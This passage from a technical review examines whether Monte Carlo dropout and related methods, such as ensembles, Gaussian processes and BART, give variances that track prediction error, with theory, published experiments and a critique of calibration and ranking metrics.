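If dropout can also set inputs to zero, the variance is no longer always convex. But Foong and colleagues prove that, for any set of points surrounding the origin, the variance at the origin is no greater than the largest variance among those points. This holds because the inputs at the origin are already zero, so dropping them adds no variance there. Analysts usually centre their inputs, which puts the origin in the middle of the data, often in a gap between clusters.

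Input dropout also limits how far the variance can shrink, in networks of any depth. With a single input, a dropout rate of 0.1 means that at least a tenth of the passes ignore the input and give the same output at every x. Foong and colleagues show that if the dropout standard deviation is below s at two inputs, their average predictions can differ by at most 2s√(2/rate), which is about 8.9s at a rate of 0.1. If the predictions at two house sizes differ by 3, the standard deviation must be at least about 0.34 at one of them, even after training on a million sales. Gal and colleagues avoid this limit by learning the dropout rates, and the rate for the input layer fell to essentially zero on all their regression datasets.

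### Deeper networks

The convexity result fails for networks with two or more hidden layers. Foong and colleagues prove that such a network can approximate any continuous mean function and any continuous variance function at the same time, over a bounded region and at any dropout rate, provided the inputs are not dropped out.

Their construction adds two identical units to the second hidden layer, with output weights of 1 and −1. When both units are on or both are off, they cancel. When only one is on, the output moves up or down by a(x), the value of the units at x. The average prediction doesn't change, and the variance is 2p(1 − p)a(x)², or 0.18a(x)² for p = 0.9. Since the first layer can give a(x) almost any shape, the variance can be large anywhere.

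But training does not find such solutions. Foong and colleagues trained networks with 1 to 10 hidden layers on the two clusters, using a dropout rate of 0.05. They compared each network's standard deviation with that of the exact infinite-width posterior at 300 points on the line between the clusters. The dropout standard deviation was often about a tenth of the exact one in the gap and somewhat larger than the exact one at the clusters, and adding layers did not help. With a narrower prior, dropout was less overconfident in the gap but more underconfident at the data.

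To give training a good start, they also fitted the mean and variance of a network with two hidden layers to those of an exact posterior, then gradually switched to the usual dropout objective. The bulge disappeared. The objective is therefore at least part of the cause, and better optimisation alone would not fix the problem.

Foong and colleagues then used the variances to choose training data. The dataset describes ship propulsion systems and has 14 inputs and 11,934 clustered cases. They trained each model on 5 random cases, then added 50 more one at a time, each time choosing the case with the largest variance and retraining. The table shows the root mean squared error on test data, where always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.

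| Hidden layers | Exact posterior, largest variance | Exact posterior, random choice | Dropout, largest variance | Dropout, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Compared with random choice, choosing cases by variance cut the error by about a factor of three with the exact posterior of the infinitely wide network, but tripled it with dropout and one hidden layer. Deeper dropout networks gained little or nothing. The one-layer network's variance did not fall at clusters that had already been sampled heavily, so selection by variance kept returning to them and missed other clusters entirely. The variance failed to shrink in the one-weight example too, but here it did so even though Foong and colleagues adjusted the weight decay to the amount of data. They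 picked this dataset because they had already seen approximate Bayesian methods fail on it, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is.

### A test in one and two dimensions

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested shrinkage and growth together on a known function,

f(x) = sin(4x) + r₀ + r₁x + (r₂ + ½)x²

with r₀, r₁ and r₂ drawn at random. The inputs ran from −1.3 to 1.3, but the training data left out the interval from −0.5 to 0.5. They used 15, 50 and 150 observations and noise levels of 0.05 and 0.2. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units, a dropout rate of 0.15 and a fixed weight decay. For comparison, they fitted a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network of the same depth, whose posterior they sampled with a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

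All three methods approximated the function better with more data, including inside the gap. The 95% intervals of the Gaussian process and the sampled network were narrow near the data and wider in the gap and beyond the ends. The dropout intervals had nearly the same width everywhere. The convexity theorem doesn't apply because the network had two hidden layers, so the flat variance is a result of training.

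Raising the noise from 0.05 to 0.2 widened the dropout intervals, which seems to contradict the one-weight formula. This is probably because a flexible network with 50 observations fits some of the noise, which changes its weights and therefore its dropout variance. The extra width was again about the same at all inputs, in the gap as well as near the data. The sampled network's variance near the data hardly changed with the noise.

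The two-dimensional test used a smooth surface with ripples inside a central circle, and all the training data came from outside it. Djupskås and colleagues trained the Gaussian process on 500 observations and the dropout network, now with 124 units per layer, on 10,000 to get a similar fit on the training data. The Gaussian process had a larger variance inside the circle. The dropout variance was constant across the surface, although the network's errors were large inside the circle.

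The evidence is limited because the networks were small, the dropout rate was 0.15 throughout, and the conclusions about the shape of the variance come mainly from plots. A learned dropout rate would probably have changed the width of the intervals more than their shape, but Djupskås and colleagues did not test this. They say further experiments are necessary before anyone can fully reject the method.

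Djupskås and colleagues found a partial remedy in training several networks from different random starting weights and pooling their dropout passes. Each network's dropout variance was still flat, but the networks disagreed most where data were scarce. The pooled variance includes this disagreement, as it does with BART's pooled chains, so the intervals widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, much like those of the Gaussian process. Their shape was even closer to that of the Bayesian methods when the networks were trained without dropout. The improvement therefore comes from the ensemble rather than the masks, and it requires training a new network for each starting point.

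## How can one test whether a variance tracks actual error?

Plots like those of Djupskås and colleagues show how a variance changes over one or two inputs. With more inputs, one needs a numerical metric. Some common metrics measure ranking, others measure calibration, and others combine both with the accuracy of the predictions.

Suppose a test set has four kinds of house, with many sales of each. The table shows the average squared error for each kind and the variances that three hypothetical models give.

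| Kind of house | Average squared error | Small | Shuffled | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Small variances rank the houses perfectly but are ten times too small, so multiplying them by ten would correct them. The Shuffled variances are right on average, but their correlation with the average squared errors is zero, and no rescaling would change that.

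The next table gives their scores and those of the correct variances on the usual tests, for normal errors and a very large test set.

| Test | Small | Shuffled | Constant | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation with squared error | 0.28 | 0 | undefined | 0.28 |
| Spearman correlation with squared error | 0.27 | −0.01 | undefined | 0.27 |
| Expected normalised calibration error | 216% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
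| Coverage of 95% intervals | 46% | 91% | 94% | 95% |
| Average log-likelihood | −4.36 | −1.15 | −1.07 | −1.01 |
| n-MeRCI | 0.91 | 1.21 | 1 | 0.91 |

### Comparing variances with errors in bins

To check calibration, Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, sort the test cases by stated variance and divide them into bins of equal size, since few cases share exactly the same variance. In each bin they compute the root mean variance (RMV), which is the square root of the average stated variance, and the root mean squared error (RMSE). The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) is the average over bins of

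|RMV − RMSE| / RMV

For the Small variances at the first kind of house, the RMV is √0.02 = 0.141 and the RMSE is √0.2 = 0.447. The gap between them, divided by the RMV, is 2.16, or 216%. The other three kinds give the same figure. Variances ten times too large would score 68%. ENCE penalizes overconfidence more than caution because it divides the gap by the RMV. The formula varies between papers. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) uses the squares of RMV and RMSE, which would give the Small variances a score of 900%.

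The Constant variance is the same for every house, yet its ENCE is perfect. Levi and colleagues therefore also report the spread of the stated standard deviations divided by their mean. This ratio is zero for the Constant variance, but it is the same for the Small, Shuffled and correct variances, so it detects only a lack of variation. A better check is to bin the cases by an input, which *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) calls a test of adaptivity, as opposed to binning by variance, which it calls a test of consistency. If the four kinds of house are the bins, the Constant variance has an ENCE of 21%.

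Calibration doesn't imply accuracy. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) points out that even a model that always predicts 0 can be perfectly calibrated if its variance is large enough to account for its errors.

On a finite test set, ENCE is above zero even when the variances are correct. The RMSE in each bin differs from its true value by chance, and these differences can't cancel because ENCE takes absolute values. With k normal errors per bin, a perfectly calibrated model has an ENCE of about 1/√(πk). A simulation in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* (Pernot, 2023) gave about 5% for 5,000 cases in 36 bins. With 200 cases in 10 bins, ENCE would be about 13%.

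Pernot suggests computing ENCE for several numbers of bins, plotting it against the square root of the number of bins, and checking whether the fitted line could have an intercept of zero. For 13,885 predictions of molecular energies, ENCE was about 5% with 15 bins, but the intercept was 1.9%. The real calibration error was therefore smaller than the reported one, though still distinguishable from zero.

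A few very large errors can also dominate a bin. *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values* (2024) describes ENCE as unreliable when the errors have heavy tails. Pernot instead divides each error by its stated standard deviation and checks that the results have a variance of 1 in every bin, a check that is less sensitive to outliers.

### Coverage and log-likelihood

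The Small intervals are √10 ≈ 3.2 times too narrow and contain 46% of outcomes instead of 95%. The Shuffled intervals contain 91% of outcomes, which is the average of almost 100% for the first and third kinds of house and 83% for the other two.

Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, found this kind of cancellation in real data. They trained nine random forests, which average many separately grown trees, to predict a chemical property of molecules. Seven had almost perfect coverage at every level, although their low variances were too small and their high variances too large.

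Measured coverage also varies by chance. According to *On the role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization* (2023), the variance of measured coverage for a calibrated model is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the intended coverage and n is the number of test cases. With 100 cases and 95% intervals, the standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points, so measured coverage of 91% would not be strong evidence that a model is miscalibrated.

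Levi and colleagues prove that even random uncertainties can have perfect coverage. In their example, every outcome comes from a standard normal distribution, and the model predicts a Cauchy distribution whose width is the absolute value of an unrelated normal draw. The ratio of two independent standard normal draws follows a standard Cauchy distribution, so the intervals have exactly the right coverage at every level, although their widths carry no information about the errors. They also assigned random standard deviations to simulated data and recalibrated the predicted distributions with a standard method. Coverage was then almost perfect, but the binned comparison showed that the variances were unrelated to the errors.

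A model can always raise its coverage by widening its intervals, so some scores also include the width. The interval score for a 95% interval is its width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. The coverage width-based criterion (CWC) is the average width divided by the range of the outcomes, and if coverage falls below 95%, it multiplies this by

1 + e^(50 × (0.95 − coverage))

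This factor jumps from 1 to 2 as soon as coverage drops below 95%. A correct model's measured coverage falls below 95% about half the time, so chance alone can double the model's score.

For a stated variance v and an error e, the log-likelihood of a normal prediction is −½[log(2πv) + e²/v]. In the example, it is much higher for the Shuffled variances than for the Small ones, though only the Small ones help show which predictions to trust. The correct variances score only 0.06 higher than the Constant one. The score also depends on accuracy, and Rasmussen and colleagues note that an accurate model with random variances can score higher than a less accurate model with good ones.

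Log-likelihood changes little when the predicted spread is slightly wrong. Making every standard deviation 10% too small lowers it by only 0.012 per case. In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025) simulated perfectly calibrated predictions on real datasets, then distorted them in this and other ways. Log-likelihood and the interval score generally failed to detect the 10% reduction. Expected normalized calibration error (ENCE) and the coverage width-based criterion (CWC) were the most dependable measures overall, although every measure performed worse on the smallest datasets.

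Whether a method seems to work can also depend on the measure used. Wibbeke and colleagues applied four recalibration methods to networks trained on 16 real datasets. In nearly every case, at least one measure improved and another got worse.

### The ceiling on correlation

The Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, and the Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of their ranks. Neither depends on scale, so the Small and correct variances have the same scores. Squared and absolute errors give the same Spearman correlation because they have the same order.

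In the example, even the correct variances have a Pearson correlation of only 0.28 with the squared errors, because a single squared error is a very noisy measurement of the variance behind it. An input with a large variance often has a small error by chance. We can calculate how much this noise lowers the correlation.

Let e = √v × z, where v is the correct variance and z is an independent standard normal number. Across the test cases, v has mean μ and standard deviation cμ, so c measures how much the variances differ from one another. Since E[z²] = 1 and E[z⁴] = 3,

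Cov(v, e²) = E[v²] − μ² = c²μ²

Var(e²) = 3E[v²] − μ² = 3(1 + c²)μ² − μ² = (3c² + 2)μ²

The correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations:

c²μ² / (cμ × μ√(3c² + 2)) = c / √(3c² + 2)

If the predicted variances are correct and the errors are normal, the correlation between variance and squared error is 0.30 when the variances' coefficient of variation, c, is 0.5, and 0.45 when c = 1. It never exceeds 1/√3 ≈ 0.58, however much the variances differ. Heavy-tailed errors lower this limit, for example to 1/√6 ≈ 0.41 for the Laplace distribution, where E[z⁴] = 6. Correlating the standard deviation with the absolute error instead raises the limit for normal errors to √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, so interpreting a reported correlation requires knowing which pair of quantities the paper used.

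Economists encountered this ceiling decades ago, when models that forecast the variance of daily exchange-rate movements seemed almost useless judged by R², the squared correlation between the forecasts and the actual squared movements. Andersen and Bollerslev (1998), in *Answering the Skeptics*, showed that R² can't exceed 1/3 for a correct model with normal errors, which is the same limit as a correlation of 0.58. Their forecasts for the German mark and the Japanese yen against the dollar had R² values of 0.047 and 0.026. If the models had been exactly right, the expected values would still have been only 0.064 and 0.096.

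The Spearman correlation can come close to 1 if the variances differ by many orders of magnitude, but with more typical variances it too is low. Rasmussen and colleagues drew normal errors with standard deviations between 0.5 and 1.5, a range they consider realistic for chemical data, and found a Spearman correlation of 0.31. They note that people interpret such values differently. One group took values of 0.2 to 0.65 as a sign that its uncertainties were useful, while another took 0.52 as a reason not to rely on the ranking of its uncertainties.

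They calculate what the correlation should be if the variances were accurate. They draw an artificial error for each test case from a normal distribution with the stated variance, compute the Spearman correlation, and repeat this about 1,000 times. For a random forest trained on 150,000 molecules, the simulated correlation was 0.21 and the measured one 0.14. The variances were worse than they should have been, but the measured correlation was only 0.07 below the simulated value, compared with 0.86 below a perfect correlation of 1. Errors in the bin with the highest variances were nearly twice as large as in the bin with the lowest, so the variances still had some use.

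Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression*, advise against using the Spearman correlation at all, partly because it was only 0.03 for the true distribution of a simulated dataset whose noise varied with the input. The noise standard deviation was 0.4|cos(1.5πx)|, for which c is 0.71 and the Pearson ceiling is 0.38. The Spearman correlation should be of similar size, so 0.03 suggests a mistake in the calculation.

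### Error curves and n-MeRCI

Another test of ranking is to discard the cases with the largest variances and see whether the error of the rest falls. In the example, discarding one kind of house at a time in the order given by the Small variances lowers the average squared error from 0.5 to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. In the order given by the Shuffled variances, the error goes from 0.5 to 0.47, up to 0.6 and down to 0.4. A curve of these errors is easy to interpret for anyone who plans to hand the most uncertain cases to a person, since it shows the error on the cases that remain.

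To turn the curve into one number, researchers often compare it with an "oracle" curve, made by discarding the cases with the largest actual errors first. The area between the two curves is called the area under the sparsification error (AUSE), and 0 is supposed to be perfect. But no variance can predict the random error in a single case. When Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues simulated constant noise, even the true distribution had an almost flat curve and an AUSE of 0.59. *Measuring and Modeling Uncertainty Degree for Monocular Depth Estimation* adds that a more accurate model can have a smaller area even if its uncertainty is no better.

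 For that reason that 2023 paper measures uncertainty with the Spearman correlation instead.

Pernot (2022), in *Confidence curves for UQ validation*, replaces the oracle with a simulated reference, much as Rasmussen and colleagues do for the Spearman correlation. The reference is the average curve for artificial errors drawn with the stated variances. It depends on the scale of the variances, so the comparison also tests calibration. If the real curve lies below the reference, the variances are too large. *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (2023) recommends computing the curves with the RMSE, because the reference then doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution. It also recommends against dividing by the overall error, because that would remove the scale.

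n-MeRCI, short for normalised mean rescaled confidence interval, has a similar problem with its zero point. Moukari, Simon and colleagues (2019), in *n-MeRCI*, multiply all the standard deviations by one factor, chosen so that 95% of the absolute errors are smaller than their rescaled standard deviations. They then compute

(average rescaled standard deviation − mean absolute error) / (95th percentile of absolute errors − mean absolute error)

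A constant standard deviation scores 1. A score of 0 requires each standard deviation to equal the actual error of its case, which no correct variance can do. In the example, the correct variances score 0.91, barely better than a constant. A score is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison on the same data. Moukari and colleagues report 0.9 for dropout on a toy problem, which looks poor mainly because another method reached 0.22 on the same problem.

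### What noisy labels do to the correlation

A real test set contains only observed outcomes, which include noise. Suppose the posterior variance is perfect and has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1 across the test cases. Then c is 1, and the correlation between the variance and the squared error against the true function is 0.45.

Now measure the error against labels with a constant noise variance of 1. The variance of this error is the posterior variance plus 1, which has mean 1.1 and still has standard deviation 0.1, so c falls to 0.1/1.1 = 0.091. The correlation becomes

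0.091 / √(3 × 0.091² + 2) ≈ 0.06

A low correlation between the variance and errors measured against labels may reflect noisy labels rather than a bad variance estimate. Using the predictive variance doesn't help when it only adds the same noise variance to every case, because adding a constant leaves the correlation unchanged. If there were no relationship at all, the measured correlation would have a standard error of about 1/√n, so one needs about 1,000 test cases to distinguish a correlation of 0.06 from zero.

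A less noisy target raises the highest correlation we can expect. If we measure the outcome ten times at each test input and average the results, the noise variance falls to 0.1 and the expected correlation rises to 0.30. With 100 measurements, it rises to 0.43. Andersen and Bollerslev similarly replaced each day's squared price movement with the sum of its squared five-minute movements. In their simulated model of the mark, this raised R² from 0.06 to 0.48 for the same forecasts.

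Without repeated measurements, one can group cases into bins by posterior variance, provided the noise is constant. If the posterior variances are accurate, the average squared label error in each bin should equal the posterior variance plus the noise variance, so a plot of average squared error against posterior variance should have a slope of 1. If the posterior variances are all ten times too small, the slope is 10. Measuring an average squared error of 1.1 with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 1,000 cases per bin. If the noise changes with the input, the slope reflects both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

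### Which variance to compare with which error

A test should compare the posterior variance with (f(x) − m(x))², the squared error against the noise-free function, and the predictive variance with (y − m(x))², the squared error against observed labels. The first comparison usually requires a simulation.

A correct variance can seem badly off when it is compared with the wrong kind of error. Suppose the posterior variance of the function is 0.1 and the noise variance is 1. If both are correct, the average squared label error is 1.1, so the posterior variance seems 11 times too small, and its 95% credible intervals contain only about 45% of the labels. The predictive variance of 1.1 seems 11 times too large when compared with the squared error in the function, which averages 0.1.

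Noise can also hide a posterior variance that is far too small, as with BART's prediction intervals. If the noise variance is 1 and the posterior variance is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the predictive variance is 1.01 instead of 1.1, and the coverage of 95% prediction intervals falls only to 94%. Detecting that shortfall would take about 1,800 test cases.

In a simulation, it is better to generate many datasets, refit the model to each, and average the squared error at every input than to rely on a single fit. Errors at neighbouring inputs are similar, because a model that predicts too low at one house size usually does so at the next, so 1,000 test inputs from one fit may contain only a few independent errors. Averaging over datasets also reduces the random variation that limits the correlation, so the correlation can approach 1.

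If the simulation draws a new f from the model's prior for each dataset, a mismatch between the posterior variance and the average squared error points to faulty inference, such as a stuck sampler. If f is the same for every dataset, the mismatch may also come from bias.

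## What have experiments found about variance and error, and can rescaling repair the variance?

Most experiments use real data and compare the variance with errors on held-out outcomes. Many tests of dropout use only the dropout variance, which leaves out the noise, while BART's prediction intervals include it.

### Correlations between dropout variance and error

In an early test, Tsymbalov, Panov and Shapeev (2018), in *Dropout-based Active Learning for Regression*, used the same network design on different datasets, with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and a dropout rate of 0.5. They made 25 passes for each test case and correlated the standard deviation of the outputs, without a noise term, with the absolute error. The Pearson correlation was 0.93 on CT scans, where the network predicts an image's position along the body, and 0.056 on news articles, where it predicts the number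 of shares.

The data probably explain much of the difference. A CT image shows fairly clearly which part of the body it comes from, so most of the error comes from the network. The popularity of an article depends on many things that nobody recorded, and this noise hides any relationship between the dropout variance and the error in the function. The correlation for news articles was still distinguishable from zero, since its standard error with about 8,000 test articles is roughly 0.01. Among the 1% of articles with the largest standard deviations, the median error was at the 78th percentile of all errors, compared with the 50th if the variance were uninformative. For the CT images, it was at the 97.5th percentile.

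The correlation of 0.93 is suspicious because it exceeds the limit of about 0.80 for correct standard deviations and normal errors. A few cases with both a huge standard deviation and a huge error could push a sample correlation past this limit. Systematic error could do the same, as it does in the one-weight network from the previous sections. With p = 0.5 and no noise, that network predicts 0.5βx on average when the truth is βx, so its absolute error is 0.5β|x|. Its dropout standard deviation is also 0.5β|x|, which makes the correlation exactly 1. The variance tracks the error in that case because the network shrinks large predictions and also varies most on them. It is unknown whether this happened in the much larger CT network.

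Tsymbalov and colleagues used the variance to choose new training data. On seven datasets, adding the cases with the largest standard deviations gave lower errors than adding random cases, and slightly lower errors than adding those farthest from the training data. By contrast, choosing data by the variance of a one-layer dropout network tripled the error on the ship-propulsion data.

More moderate correlations are common. *Forward-Forward Learning for Regression* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared three uncertainty scores on four artificial functions. The paper's own method trains each layer of a network separately, without passing errors back through the other layers, and uses the variance among the layers' predictions as the uncertainty score. The other two scores came from dropout with ten passes and from snapshot ensembles, which combine five predictors saved from a single training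 run. None of the scores included a noise term. The table gives their Spearman correlations with the absolute error.

| Function | Dropout | Snapshot ensemble | Layer disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sin-Cos | 0.247 | 0.230 | 0.498 |
| Exp-Trig-Poly | 0.268 | 0.254 | 0.286 |
| Multi-target A | 0.438 | 0.379 | 0.742 |
| Multi-target B | 0.377 | 0.344 | 0.834 |
| Average | 0.333 | 0.302 | 0.590 |

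Noise can't explain dropout's low average rank correlation of 0.333, because the ordinary network's root mean squared error was at most 0.011 on targets that ran from −1 to 1. But 0.333 is a better result than it seems, because even correct variances usually have low rank correlations with error, and estimating the variance from only ten passes adds chance variation that lowers them further.

The comparison also involves two different sets of errors, since each score is tested on the errors of its own network. On the two multi-target functions, where layer disagreement did best, the layer-trained network's error was about twice the ordinary network's, which may have made its errors easier to detect.

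### Radiotherapy doses

The correlations were higher in a medical application. Tan, Wang and McBeth (2024), in *Deep Evidential Learning for Radiotherapy Dose Prediction*, trained networks to predict the radiation dose at each point in three-dimensional scans of patients with head and neck cancer. They used 200 patients for training, 40 for tuning and 100 for testing. A planning program had computed the target doses, so they contained no measurement noise.

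One study compared dropout, with 30 passes, against an ensemble of five separately trained networks and evidential learning. In evidential learning, the network outputs the parameters of a distribution over the mean and variance of the dose, which gives an epistemic and an aleatoric variance in a single pass. The dropout and ensemble variances had no noise term.

| Method | Mean absolute error (gray) | Mean variance (gray²) | Spearman, by point | Spearman, by patient |
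|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 3.28 | 2.12 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Ensemble | 3.10 | 3.42 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Evidential, epistemic | 3.09 | 2.80 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Evidential, aleatoric | 3.09 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

Averaging the variances and errors over all the points in a patient's scan removes much of the random variation in individual errors, so all four correlations are higher by patient than by point. Dropout's correlation of 0.73 is high enough to pick out patients whose predicted doses need a second look. With only 100 patients, however, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.81.

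Both methods' variances were too small on average. Dropout's average absolute error was 3.28, so its average squared error must have been at least 3.28² ≈ 10.8. Its variance averaged only 2.12, which is at least five times too small. By the same calculation, the ensemble's variance was at least 2.8 times too small. Tan and colleagues note that the average absolute error was about twice the square root of the average variance and regard this scale as reasonable. But if the variances were right, this ratio could not exceed 1, or 0.8 for normal errors.

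### Too small on magnets, too large on houses

In other experiments too, the dropout variance is the wrong size, sometimes too large and sometimes too small. Wager, Moustafa and colleagues (2026) predicted the Curie temperature, above which a magnet loses its permanent magnetism, from a material's chemical composition in *Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks*. Their dropout network had a second output for the noise variance, so they could test the noise variance, the dropout variance and their sum. They also fitted a Gaussian process and a bagged random forest, and repeated everything on ten random splits of the data.

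The calibration error in the table is the average gap between intended and measured coverage over many interval widths. The last column is the square root of the average stated variance.

| Variance | Root mean squared error (K) | Calibration error | Stated standard deviation (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout plus noise output | 156 | 0.039 | 123 |
| Noise output alone | 156 | 0.055 | 117 |
| Dropout alone | 156 | 0.256 | 36 |
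| Gaussian process | 123 | 0.099 | 159 |
| Bagged random forest | 125 | 0.254 | 45 |

The dropout variance alone is far from calibrated, but this comparison is unfair because the measured temperatures contain noise. A fairer test uses the Gaussian process, which had the same inputs. Its average squared error of about 15,000 K² includes all the noise, so the noise variance can't be larger than that. The dropout network's average squared error was about 24,500 K², so at least 9,500 K² of it must be error in the network's estimated function. The dropout variance averaged only about 1,270 K², less than a seventh of that error.

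Adding the noise output corrected the coverage, but the total variance was still too small, at about 15,000 K², or roughly 60% of the average squared error. Its calibration error was nevertheless the lowest in the table. Coverage measures only whether an outcome falls inside an interval, so a few very large misses can dominate the squared error while hardly affecting coverage.

Wager and colleagues also discarded the most uncertain materials first and checked whether the error on the rest fell. It fell for all three versions of the dropout network's uncertainty, but least for the dropout variance alone. The random forest had the steepest fall in error of all the models even though its calibration error was 0.254, so a badly scaled variance can still rank cases well.

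An experiment on house prices gave the opposite result. Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, compared dropout with an ensemble of ten networks and with BatchEnsemble, an ensemble that needs less computation and whose ten members share most of their weights. Each network had two hidden layers of 32 units and a second output to estimate the noise. They first tested the models on a random fifth of the Californian data. They then moved cases with extreme values of the two most influential inputs from the training set to the test set, so the models had to extrapolate. The table gives approximate figures for prices rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

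| Method | Test set | Average squared error | Noise variance | Model variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Random | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| Ensemble | Random | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| BatchEnsemble | Random | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Dropout | With extreme cases | 0.29 | 0.050 | 0.176 |
| Ensemble | With extreme cases | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.386 |
| BatchEnsemble | With extreme cases | 0.032 | 0.038 | 0.073 |

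On the random test set, the dropout variance was clearly too large, since it exceeded the entire average squared error, including noise. The narrow layers may be one reason, because dropout variance is larger when the same output is spread over fewer units. On the extreme cases, the dropout network's error rose about thirtyfold. Its variance also rose and, together with the noise variance, came to 0.226, about three quarters of the error. The ensemble's predictions were much more accurate, but its predictive variance of 0.417 was 13 times its squared error. All three model variances rose on unfamiliar inputs, but none had the right size on both test sets.

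Blørstad and colleagues tested the ranking by computing the error on only the cases with the smallest predictive variance, including noise. Both ensembles ranked cases better than dropout on the house prices and on a medical dataset about diabetes. The methods had about the same overall error on the diabetes data, so dropout was worse there only at ranking. Dropout also did worse on two forecasting problems, monthly electricity production and daily temperatures, but its forecasts were also less accurate overall.

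How well a variance tracks error also depends on the amount of data near the test case. Wimer, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the performance of uncertainty quantification methods for neural network-based interatomic potentials*, trained networks to predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on each atom. They found that where similar arrangements were rare in the data, methods based on the spread of several predictions, including dropout, tended to understate the error, while networks that output a noise variance tended to overstate it. Where data were plentiful, the noise variances were competitive with ensembles.

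Two of their design choices affect how to read the calibration results. They tuned the dropout rate for accuracy, although the rate also sets the scale of the variance. They also scored calibration by the average of (s − |e|)², where s is the stated standard deviation and e is the error. For normal errors with a true standard deviation of 1, this average is s² − 1.6s + 1, which is lowest at s = 0.8. A method therefore scores slightly better when its standard deviations are 20% too small than when they are correct.

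### Dropout against ensembles in small samples

Such comparisons usually rest on a few random splits of each dataset. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked how much the results depend on which training cases are drawn. They trained six methods on one artificial and four real datasets, using training sets of 30 to 500 cases and drawing 50 different sets of each size. Every network also learned a noise variance.

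They scored the methods mainly with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For a single-number prediction it equals the absolute error, and for a predictive distribution it is lower when the distribution is narrow and close to the outcome. They then fitted a statistical model to each method's 50 scores to estimate the probability that dropout has a better average CRPS than an ensemble of networks.

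| Dataset | n = 30 | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 | n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Energy efficiency of buildings | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 | – |
| Concrete strength | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Robot arm (Kin8nm) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yacht resistance | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 | – | – |

For building energy, the results established that dropout was better with 50 training cases, but the ensemble was almost certainly better with 200. For concrete, the two methods were about equally likely to be better with 200 cases. With 500, the probability that one method was better was 0.945, just below the 0.95 that Zhan and colleagues require. The better method at one sample size may therefore be worse at another, and a ranking from one dataset can't be assumed to hold on the next.

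A method that is better on average may not do better in a new experiment. On the artificial data with 50 training cases, dropout's average CRPS was 0.192 and the ensemble's was 0.206, with standard deviations of 0.015 and 0.017 across training sets. Zhan and colleagues were practically certain that dropout was better on average, but they calculated that a single new experiment had only a 72% chance of showing this. An 80% chance would require at least 200 training cases.

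Coverage was even less stable. With 50 training cases, the measured coverage of dropout's 90% prediction intervals had a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points across training sets, so coverage in a single run could easily be 82% or 98% for a method that averages 90%.

These results rank methods but give little evidence about whether a method's variance is larger for the cases it predicts badly. CRPS also rewards accuracy, so a method can score better with a less informative variance. The correlations in the studies of radiotherapy, news articles and CT scans may also be misleading, because each comes from one split of the data and so from a single training set.

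### BART on new drug compounds

Drug companies predict how strongly a molecule will act on a biological target before they make and test it. Feng, Svetnik and colleagues (2019), in *Building Quantitative Structure−Activity Relationship Models Using Bayesian Additive Regression Trees*, tested BART on 30 of Merck's datasets for this task. They trained on the 75% of molecules that Merck had tested first and predicted the remaining 25%. This is harder than a random split because chemists move on to new kinds of molecule, but it is how a company would use the model.

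Ordinary BART used 2,000 trees. The two versions compared with it each used 200 trees for the mean. One added the rotation and perturb moves described earlier, and the other also let the noise variance depend on the molecule. The last column of the table converts each coverage into a variance, assuming normal errors centred on zero and the same shortfall for every molecule.

| Model | Average coverage of 95% prediction intervals | Implied share of the correct variance |
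|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BART | 87% | 60% |
| BART with better moves | 92% | 80% |
| Better moves and varying noise | 93% | 85% |

Most of the improvement came with the better moves, which agrees with the simulations in which a stuck sampler made credible intervals too narrow. But the number and depth of the trees also changed, so the moves may not explain all of the improvement. Feng and colleagues had detected no convergence failure in ordinary BART, so standard checks on the sampler were not enough to reveal the missing variance.

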